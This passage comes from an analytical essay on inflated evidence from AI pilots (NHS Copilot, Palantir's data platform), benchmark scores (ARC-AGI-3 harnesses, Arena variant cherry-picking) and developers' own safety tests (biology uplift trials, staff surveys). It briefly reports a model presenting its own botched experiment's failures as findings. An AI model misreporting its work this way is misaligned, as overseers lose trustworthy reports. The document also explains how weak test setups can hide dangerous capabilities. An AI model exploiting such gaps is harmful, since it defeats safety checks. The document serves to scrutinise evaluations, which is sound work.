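By June 2026 the estimate had grown, and NHS England claimed the trial had shown that a full rollout could save "millions of hours" a month. Across 505,000 people, saving 43 minutes each a day would total 7.6 million hours a month, and saving four hours each a month would total two million.

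The Next Web also reported an internal NHS England estimate that the time saved could free the equivalent of 3,600 full-time jobs for patient care. But if all 505,000 people worked full-time, saving each of them 43 minutes of a 7.5-hour day would equal about 48,000 jobs. The internal estimate may be lower because NHS England allowed for part-time staff, people who rarely use Copilot and time that would not go to patients. If so, it would be a better basis for a budget than the estimate in the announcement.

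The purchase could still be worthwhile. Each licence costs about £240. If that covers one year and an hour of staff time is worth £20 (both assumptions), each person has to make good use of 12 saved hours a year, or just over three minutes per working day, to cover the cost before any spending on training. The 3,600 jobs also come to about three minutes per person per day, so on these assumptions the deal would roughly break even. A saving of 12 minutes a day would be worth well over the cost.

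### How a figure grows

People who publicise a pilot can exaggerate its results without inventing numbers, by reporting only the highest of several estimates. According to Office Watch, the government omitted the lower figures from the NHS trial but left the top of the range open by adding "or more" to an average.

Vendors can also multiply the result by the whole workforce, which assumes that people who never asked for the tool will gain as much as those who did. Jacob West, who runs Microsoft's health business in Britain, wrote in *Why AI could be the best medicine for the NHS* that Copilot could save millions of hours a year "if scaled across the entire NHS". Later in the article he described two days a month as "liberated", although this was still the participants' estimate.

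A more careful projection separates the number of licences from the number of users:

total hours saved = licences × share of holders who use the tool × hours saved per user

If 60% of 505,000 licence holders use Copilot regularly and each saves between one and four hours a month, the total saving is between about 300,000 and 1.2 million hours a month. The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing recommended publishing ranges of this kind, which show how much the estimate depends on its assumptions.

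The customer's managers may be as keen as the vendor to report a large benefit, because they chose the product and have to defend the spending. Trust the Evidence's *Miracles happen*, a sceptical blog post, looks for the evidence behind nine AI success stories that NHS England had published. The strongest evidence the bloggers found was one hospital's evaluation of AI note-takers. Another story claimed a 29% cut in telephone queues in Sussex, but they found no public account of whether staffing or the number of calls had changed. NHS England may have unpublished evaluations, but other buyers can't check those.

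### Deciding before the evaluation ends

A government can also commit to a tool before it knows whether the tool works. The NHS Federated Data Platform is software that links patient and hospital data across NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. The American company Palantir leads the consortium, including Accenture, that supplies it. The platform is a national service, but its first three years gave the NHS a chance to test it before committing to more. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the first term ends in March 2027, and ministers would consider the platform's uptake and benefits before deciding whether to extend the contract.

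Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that ministers announced a two-year extension of the contract in November 2026. They plan to start looking for a new contract in the second half of 2027, which should take 18 months. Good Law Project, which campaigned against the deal, gives the new end date as March 2029 in *WIN* (2026). NHS England had commissioned an independent evaluation from a team at Imperial College London, but *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (Imperial College London, 2026) schedules the final report for April 2029, the month after the contract ends.

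| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Contract begins |
| January 2026 | NHS England awards the evaluation contract |
| November 2026 | Ministers announce the extension |
| March 2027 | First term ends |
| Second half of 2027 | Search for a new contract begins |
| March 2029 | Extended contract ends |
| April 2029 | Evaluators deliver their final report |

The evaluation comes too late mainly because it started late. A three-year study that started with the contract would have finished around the end of the first term, and could have given ministers interim results in November 2026. Cost was hardly an obstacle, since Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, lists the evaluation contract at £583,531 before tax, less than 0.2% of the £330 million the platform could cost over seven years.

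Ministers also had to consider what would happen to hospitals already using the software. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report that a review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty objects that the contract requires Palantir to support a handover for up to 24 months. Even if Hegarty is right, ministers could have had good reason to keep the platform for a while, but neither argument is evidence about whether the platform helps patients.

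The public evidence on that question was mostly NHS England's own comparisons of trusts before and after they adopted the platform. One of the platform's tools, OPTICA, helps hospitals plan discharges. NHS England reported a 13.58% fall in the average days of delay at trusts using OPTICA, for patients who stayed more than seven days. The Health Foundation (2026), an independent charity, compared those trusts with trusts that didn't use OPTICA and found no meaningful difference. Trusts with OPTICA were already improving before they adopted it and continued to improve at about the same rate. NHS England had presented South Tyneside and Sunderland as a success story, citing a 37% reduction, but the charity found that delays there had become markedly worse.

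An existing trend can produce a figure like NHS England's by itself. Suppose a hospital has 100 days of delay in January, and the number falls by one every month for two years. The average is 94.5 in the first year and 82.5 in the second. If the hospital installs a useless tool between the two years, a before-and-after comparison will show a 12.7% reduction that the tool did not cause.

The Health Foundation stressed that OPTICA might help staff in other ways. The foundation's analysis was observational, so it can't rule out a small benefit. But it had a comparison group, which makes it better evidence about discharges than NHS England's figures.

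The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, a July 2026 statement from Britain's statistics watchdog, led to clearer labelling. NHS England agreed to explain on the main benefits page that its before-and-after comparisons could not establish cause and effect. It had added a similar warning to its methods page only in June. It also agreed to make clear that the organisations using the platform had written the case studies and that it had not verified them. The BMJ's *Palantir* reported that NHS England's statistical teams had not cleared the platform's figures before publication. Requiring their approval for press releases as well as technical pages would have been a simple safeguard.

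Claims about how many trusts were benefiting were also challenged. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list*, relays the *Guardian*'s report that NHS England had listed 137 trusts as "realising benefits". The campaign group Medact found through information requests to hospital trusts that 29 of those listed were not using all or most of the system. NHS England deleted the list a few days before ministers announced the extension. The other 108 trusts may well have been using the system, but use alone doesn't show a benefit.

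Imperial College London's draft plan is much stronger. The evaluators will decide how to analyse the data before looking at outcomes, compare trusts with and without each tool where the data allow, and deliberately include places where the rollout has been slow. They will report staff time savings separately from cash savings. They consider random assignment infeasible and inappropriate for a service that is already operating, so they may not be able to separate the platform's effect from other changes in the hospitals. NHS England might have avoided part of this problem in 2024 by drawing lots among willing trusts to decide which started first.

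The evaluators are starting with OPTICA and a tool for managing operating theatres. If NHS England publishes the results as soon as they are ready, they could still influence the new contract.

### Free pilots and the right to publish

A vendor can make a pilot look like a better deal by charging little or nothing for it. Suppose a drafting tool saves each case worker $300 worth of time a year. It looks like a bargain during a free pilot, and at a discounted first-year price of $200, the office still gains $100 per licence. If the licence then renews at $360, the office loses $60 a year and is $20 worse off per licence by the end of the third year.

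By then the office may find it hard to leave, because it has trained its staff and rearranged its work around the product. If returning to the old system would cost $150 per person, another year at a $60 loss looks cheaper than switching, so the vendor doesn't need to mislead anyone about the tool's effect to win the renewal. To avoid this, the customer should get the renewal price in writing before the pilot and use it in every calculation of value.

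Free access also makes usage weaker evidence that a product is useful. Staff will try something that costs their department nothing, and a manager who hasn't paid for it has less reason to ask whether it works. Still, a free pilot with a good comparison group can measure time and errors as accurately as a paid one, and a small charity may have no other way to test a product. The customer should pay for the evaluation if it can, even when the vendor pays for the licences.

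Contract terms can stop bad results from reaching other buyers. Some clauses, like the one the law school negotiated away, bar the customer from testing the product at all. Milder ones allow testing but require the vendor's permission to publish the results.

If a poor tool has a 10% chance of a favourable result in each pilot, a vendor that runs five pilots has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting at least one favourable result. If the vendor can also block unfavourable reports, it can ensure that only the favourable results are made public.

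Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep some things private, such as an unfixed security flaw. A contract can keep such details confidential and give the vendor a month to point out factual errors, while leaving the customer free to publish the results. If customers also announced every pilot before it began, outsiders could count the pilots that never produced a report.

### How much to discount a favourable report

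Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much a favourable report should change a buyer's mind:

chance the tool is good = (p × g) ÷ (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the buyer's estimate, before reading the report, of the probability that the tool is good. The variable g is the share of good tools that get favourable reports, and b is the share of poor tools that get them.

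Suppose a buyer thinks a tool has a 50% chance of being good. If vendors' pilots produce favourable reports for 95% of good tools and 60% of poor ones, a favourable report raises the buyer's estimate to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.30), or 61%. If independent evaluators give favourable reports to 90% of good tools and 10% of poor ones, a favourable report raises it to 90%. These rates are illustrative.

| Source of the report | Good tools reported favourably | Poor tools reported favourably | Belief after a favourable report | Belief after an unfavourable report |
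|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Independent evaluator | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The vendor's favourable report is weak evidence because poor tools often get one too. An unfavourable report from the vendor is much stronger evidence, because only 5% of good tools get one, against 40% of poor tools. It lowers the buyer's belief that the tool is good from 50% to 11%, almost as far as an unfavourable independent report would. This is why Microsoft's finding that Copilot did not significantly change the number of documents people completed deserves weight. An unfavourable finding counts for less if reporting it does the vendor no harm, or if critics had already made the problem public.

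A competitor's unfavourable report calls for as much scepticism as a vendor's favourable one, because each finding favours the company reporting it. Campaigners against Palantir also take a side, but Medact's count of trusts is more persuasive than a campaigner's opinion would be, because the trusts themselves supplied the answers.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored medical studies were 1.27 times as likely to favour the product, which gives some idea of how large the discount should be. If half the tools are good, the independent evaluators in the table give favourable reports to 100 of every 200. Multiplying by 1.27 gives 127 favourable sponsored reports. If 95 of those are for good tools, the other 32 are for poor ones, and a favourable sponsored report raises the probability that a tool is good to 95/127, or 75%.

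In the table, the vendor produces 155 favourable reports for the same 200 tools, which is a considerably stronger bias than Lundh and colleagues found. That assumption may be reasonable for a pilot with no comparison group, since poor tools can pass such a test easily, but it would be too harsh for a vendor's well-run randomised trial.

The gap between advertised and measured savings for AI note-takers can't be used to calculate an equivalent ratio for AI, because the comparison covers only three products and the gap reflects weaker study designs as well as commercial interest.

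A buyer can often judge a report by asking how likely the same report would be if the tool were poor. Even a poor tool with 30,000 users would probably have 86 who could describe a success. If the 43 minutes came from nominated case studies, g and b are both close to 100%, and the figure should hardly change anyone's mind about Copilot.

Repeating a result doesn't add evidence. The government, Microsoft and NHS England all publicised the same 43-minute result. In the example, a reader who treated four mentions of one vendor's report as four separate pilots would raise their belief from 50% to 86%, when it should rise only to 61%.

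### Results from older versions

A pilot tests the version of a tool that existed at the time, so an old pilot may understate what current tools can do, as METR's 2025 trial of coding tools probably does.

Buyers can account for improvements made since a report was published. Suppose an unfavourable independent report from two years ago lowered a buyer's belief that a tool was good to 10%. If half the poor tools of that kind have since become good, and the good ones have stayed good, the chance that this tool is good is now 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5, or 55%. The old report is now almost no help in judging the tool, so the buyer needs a new test.

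The estimate that half have improved should be based on evidence about similar tools, because a vendor can always call a bad result outdated. Vendors are less quick to dismiss good results as outdated. West promised that Dragon Copilot would save "more than five minutes per consultation", about the same saving Microsoft had advertised for the product's predecessor. West called this early evidence but did not identify the study or the version tested.

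## Developers' tests of what their models can do

Developers also publish evidence about their own models when they release them, mostly scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Like the time saved in a pilot, these scores depend partly on choices made by people who want them to be high.

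### How a developer produces a score

The developer chooses the benchmarks, much as a vendor chooses a pilot's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Claude led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Each company could therefore truthfully publish a chart with its own model on top.

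The prompts and tools a model is given also affect its test results. The software around a model, which researchers call its harness, determines what the model can see, which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, through the harness or in other ways. It resembles the help that Nabla's staff gave doctors in Los Angeles, but a developer can sell the same harness to every customer.

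A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The 83% figure is fair for a programmer who can run five versions of a program through automatic tests and keep one that works. The 30% figure is more useful to a lawyer who would have to read five draft contracts to find a good one.

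The grading in these tests corresponds to a pilot's outcome measure. A program may check the answer, a person may mark it against a list of requirements, or another AI model may judge it. The benchmark itself can also be faulty. In October 2026, Epoch published verdicts on four benchmarks and called three of them flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had too little information to judge another four.

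Finally, the developer decides which scores to publish. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work. There may be an ordinary reason, such as the benchmark having become too easy, but readers can't tell why the score is missing.

Developers' tests avoid some of the worst problems with pilots. Nobody has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, no enthusiasts volunteer, and two models can be given the same tasks. Outsiders can also repeat many of the tests. Repeating Sutter Health's pilot would take another hundred clinicians, whereas rerunning a benchmark takes access to the model, the questions and some money. But a run can be expensive (one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000), and outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps private.

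### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a model learns something unfamiliar. The model plays simple games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at 100%, but that score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup, according to the foundation's figures as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

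The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. With the adapter, it also keeps the private reasoning behind its earlier moves, and the software condenses a long history into a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full set of results for the previous version, at each level of reasoning effort a user can select:

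| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, OpenAI adapter | Rounded cost, standard setup | Rounded cost, OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

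The adapter runs cost less at every level, so the better score from OpenAI's setup was not simply the result of more computing. The 99.9% is the best of six results, but the worst was 96.7%, so picking the best made little difference.

OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly, and OpenAI's staff found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When they fixed both problems, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already used these settings. ARC Prize replied that standardised settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol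 beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both sides had a point, and ARC Prize now reports both conditions. The standard score is better for comparing models through one plain interface, while the adapter score better predicts what a customer will get from OpenAI's own products. A firm whose software discards the model's reasoning should expect something closer to the standard result. The choice of score can also change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz gave Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, almost nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra. The results page lists Claude at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter of its own, which puts it about two points behind Astra.

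Comparing scores from different setups is an easy mistake to make. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, an apparent gain of 92 percentage points in two months. But the 7.8% comes from the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The gain on that setup was 55 points, so about 40% of the apparent improvement came from changing the harness. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's effect, because by this calculation most of the improvement came from the model.

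### The best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores, on a scale where

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, not counting ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many model variants privately on the Arena before releasing one. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The lead researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, a competitor that also submits models to the Arena.

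Testing several variants privately and publishing only the best result tends to inflate the published score. Suppose two variants each have a true score of 1200, but chance variation in the votes makes each equally likely to measure 1190 or 1210. Both will measure 1190 one time in four, so a developer that publishes the better result will report 1210 the other three times. The published score will average 1205, which is 5 points above the true score of either variant.

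The bias grows with the number of variants. The next figures assume that every variant has a true score of 1200 and that chance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which corresponds to a margin of error of about ±20:

| Variants tested | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

Singh and colleagues tried this with real votes by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

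LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply didn't address the incentive to cherry-pick.

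LMArena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested gains of 50 to 100 points, but LMArena pointed out that this result depended on how much they assumed scores would differ between variants. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead over another would be expected to win 51.6% of the votes between them. That difference is negligible to a user but can affect a model's ranking.

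The bias also shrinks as new votes come in. If the winning variant's score is 20 points too high after 1,000 votes, and the next 3,000 votes carry no bias, the score will end up about five points too high. But journalists write about a model in its first week, when the bias has had little time to shrink. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Pilots have no such correction, because nobody keeps collecting data after a result like the 43 minutes is published.

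Variants also differ in real ways, and LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if the answers that win votes on the Arena are also what users want elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests in the Arena's style. The model won 23.5% of comparisons without Arena data and 49.9% when that data made up 70% of its training mix, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result does not carry over to human votes because an AI model judges ArenaHard. Even so, some school programmes show a similar pattern, with gains that appear only on tests written by the programmes' own developers.

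Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could count the private variants but could not see their final scores.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

An outside organisation that builds a benchmark can still depend on a developer. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of its problems. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

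Epoch tested o3 after OpenAI released it to the public in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch used a later version of the problem set. These differences mattered little to customers, since the model they could buy was the one that scored about 10%.

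That episode is weak evidence about current models. Epoch found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier, according to ProPakistani. Anthropic didn't commission the benchmark, so OpenAI's early access to the problems can't explain that score. Fable 5's result also makes OpenAI's 98% for GPT-6 Astra much easier to believe.

### Epoch's test on its own work

An accurate test score can still be a poor guide to whether a model can do a job. Epoch tested this in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a human colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the requirements.

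Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard of Epoch's staff on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

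A model can meet most of the requirements in every task and still fail them all. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. A model that meets 65% of requirements would complete the whole task about 1% of the time. That rises to 14% of the time for a model that meets 82% of requirements, and 60% for one that meets 95%. A modest rise in the share of requirements met can therefore turn a model that needs constant correction into one that an employer can use for the task without supervision.

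Epoch made its results look worse for AI by removing a chart-making task before publishing the October results. Claude Fable 5.1 could already do the task acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered is sensible for tracking what remains, but it makes it less likely that any model will pass a task. The 17-point gap also calls for caution because it amounts to 187 points in total across 11 tasks, which large differences on two or three tasks could produce.

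Another test of professional work ranked the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it weak at software engineering. They drew their 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design and finance, and left out others, such as government. A firm choosing between the two models would have to consider whether its work is more like Epoch's or a chip designer's.

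### Claims that held up

ARC Prize had no stake in OpenAI's complaint about its harness, and its own runs confirmed that the two settings made a large difference. ARC Prize also measured the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised for GPT-6 Astra, using games it does not release to the public. Dismissing either claim because it favoured OpenAI would have been a mistake.

Mathematics offers a stronger check. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). Readers still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, but they don't have to trust OpenAI about the proof. Such a proof shows what a model can do at its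 best, but not how often it succeeds. Most office work can't be checked this way, because no program can verify qualities such as the tact of a letter.

Sceptical forecasts have a poor record too. Before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they solved. By September, GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he noted that it had reached 94% by September.

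Those forecasts were about benchmarks, so they can't show that benchmarks predict useful work. Scores on tests of paid work are rising too, from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had a better harness, so not all of the increase came from the models.

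### How much to discount a developer's score

The evidence doesn't support a single percentage for how much developers' tests raise scores. Lundh and colleagues could compare sponsored and independent drug studies because there were many of both, but for AI models there are only scattered cases, and their results vary. When OpenAI's models were moved from its own setup to the standard one on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 65%, GPT-6 Astra's by 37% and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30%, a roughly twofold range from one developer on one benchmark. On FrontierMath, o3's score fell by about 60%, but both the model and the test had changed.

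How much to discount a score depends on what it is used for. If an independent group has rerun the test on the released model, with a setup the buyer will use, the score needs little or no discount as a measure of performance on that benchmark. If only the developer has run the test, a buyer needs to know the harness, the number of attempts and the number of variants. If the developer reports the number of variants and the margin of error, a reader can estimate the bias from picking the best variant, as in the Arena example. If the developer reports none of these details, a high score is weak evidence.

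A benchmark score doesn't predict how well a model will do a particular job, however much a reader lowers it. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same on Epoch's index, but one met 17 percentage points more of the requirements on Epoch's work. Cutting both index scores by a third would not have shown that difference. The letter-writing office would learn more by giving both models the same 50 of last month's letters and having someone grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The test would take a few days instead of a pilot's three months, and the office could repeat it when the next versions came out.

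## Developers' tests of whether their models are safe

People outside an AI company cannot veto its decision that a new model is safe to release, whereas an office can decline to buy a model that writes bad letters. The developer usually designs the safety tests, sets the threshold for an alarming result, and publishes the findings in a system card, its report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. It also earns revenue from selling the model. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

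Some of these tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Others measure how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm, or how easily a user can get past its safeguards. In all of them, the developer makes the choices that a vendor makes in designing a pilot. Studies of school programmes and drugs found that sponsors tend to get favourable results even when they don't cheat. A team that has spent a year on a model has at least as much reason as those sponsors to hope for a good result.

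### Passing by finding nothing

A vendor running a sales pilot hopes to find a large effect, whereas finding no effect is convenient for a developer testing its model for a dangerous capability. Some flaws that would spoil a sales pilot therefore help a model pass a safety test.

| Flaw in the test | Effect on a sales pilot | Effect on a test for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Too few participants | May hide a real benefit | May hide a real danger |
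| Poor prompts or tools | Makes the product look weak | Makes the model look safe |
| A measure that ignores partial progress | Understates the benefit | Understates the danger |
| Users who overestimate the AI's help | Exaggerates the benefit | Exaggerates the danger |

OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model's score can depend on how it is set up for the test. Two settings had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about two-thirds, and OpenAI's staff had a commercial reason to look for the fault. In a test of whether the model could plan a cyberattack, a similar fault might have hidden as much of its ability, and the low score would have given nobody at the company a reason to investigate. Outsiders can ask whether a developer's safety tests used a setup at least as good as the one it used to get its advertised scores.

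### How many participants a trial needs

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's performance at a task, often a dangerous one. Suppose a trial has n people with the model and n without it, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n). By the usual 5% standard, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true effect, d, has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it:

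d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d², or about 16/d².

| True effect, in standard deviations | Participants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 400 |

If scores out of 10 have a standard deviation of two points, a trial with 25 people per group can reliably detect only improvements of 1.6 points or more. It would miss a true improvement of one point nearly 60% of the time.

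### Uplift trials in biology

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial the company ran on GPT-4, a model now long out of date. In the trial, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group was randomly assigned to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half used only the internet, so each comparison was between two groups of 25. Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and OpenAI published the results.

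With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that neither increase was statistically significant. It also acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects.

The result was non-significant partly because OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons at once. Researchers normally make this correction because someone who tests 25 outcomes will probably find one that looks significant by chance. For a one-sided test like OpenAI's, correcting for 25 comparisons would raise the smallest reliably detectable effect from 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.05. According to a footnote, the accuracy difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. OpenAI pointed out that, in a test for danger, missing a real effect may be far worse than raising a false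 alarm.

The experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, which was a good way to draw out what the model could do. The students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. Neither version could browse the web or run code.

A developer can avoid rewarding small trials by requiring them to rule out a dangerous effect, rather than just fail to find a significant one. Suppose it decides in advance that an improvement of two points would be dangerous. A small trial finds an improvement of one point, with a margin of error of 1.5. The result isn't significant, but the model still fails because the true effect could be 2.5 points. A larger trial finds the same one-point improvement with a margin of 0.5. That result is significant, but the model passes because the trial rules out a two-point effect, so the developer gains by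 running the larger trial.

Anthropic came closer to this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and its system card. The company adopted extra safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not shown that the model was over the threshold.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe earlier hands-on trials, including one by Anthropic, as very small, short or both. They ran a larger trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone, using non-hazardous materials, on five laboratory tasks that represented parts of the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had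 only the internet. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 40% with AI and 19% without, and so few people succeeded that the trial could show little about whether AI helped. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Within the margin of error, AI could have cut the success rate by as much as three-quarters or multiplied it by as much as 2.6, from 6.6% to about 17%.

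Other measures suggested a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but a pass-or-fail count would have missed most of what the trial found.

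The trial is more independent than one run by a developer, though the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, paid for part of it, and staff from six AI companies helped with design or operations. The funders had no authority over the design. The trial tested models from mid-2025, used by people with four hours' training, 40% of whom never showed the models a picture of their work. The results therefore can't establish that the much stronger models of late 2026 are safe, or what a skilled and patient user could do with them. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

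### Asking staff whether a model speeds up research

Developers also try to judge whether a model could automate AI research, because that might produce more dangerous models faster than anyone could learn to control them. The system card for Claude Opus 4 included a survey of people who had used the model inside Anthropic. By February 2026, most of the company's automated tests of this ability had become too easy, and a staff survey was its main evidence on Claude Opus 4.6. According to that model's system card, none of the 16 respondents thought better tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

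Sixteen people are too few to settle the question. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, and 17% of its staff disagreed, there would be about a 5% chance that the sample included none of those who disagreed (0.83^16). The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. And the question is narrow, because a model could triple the output of every senior researcher and still pass if it didn't replace a junior one.

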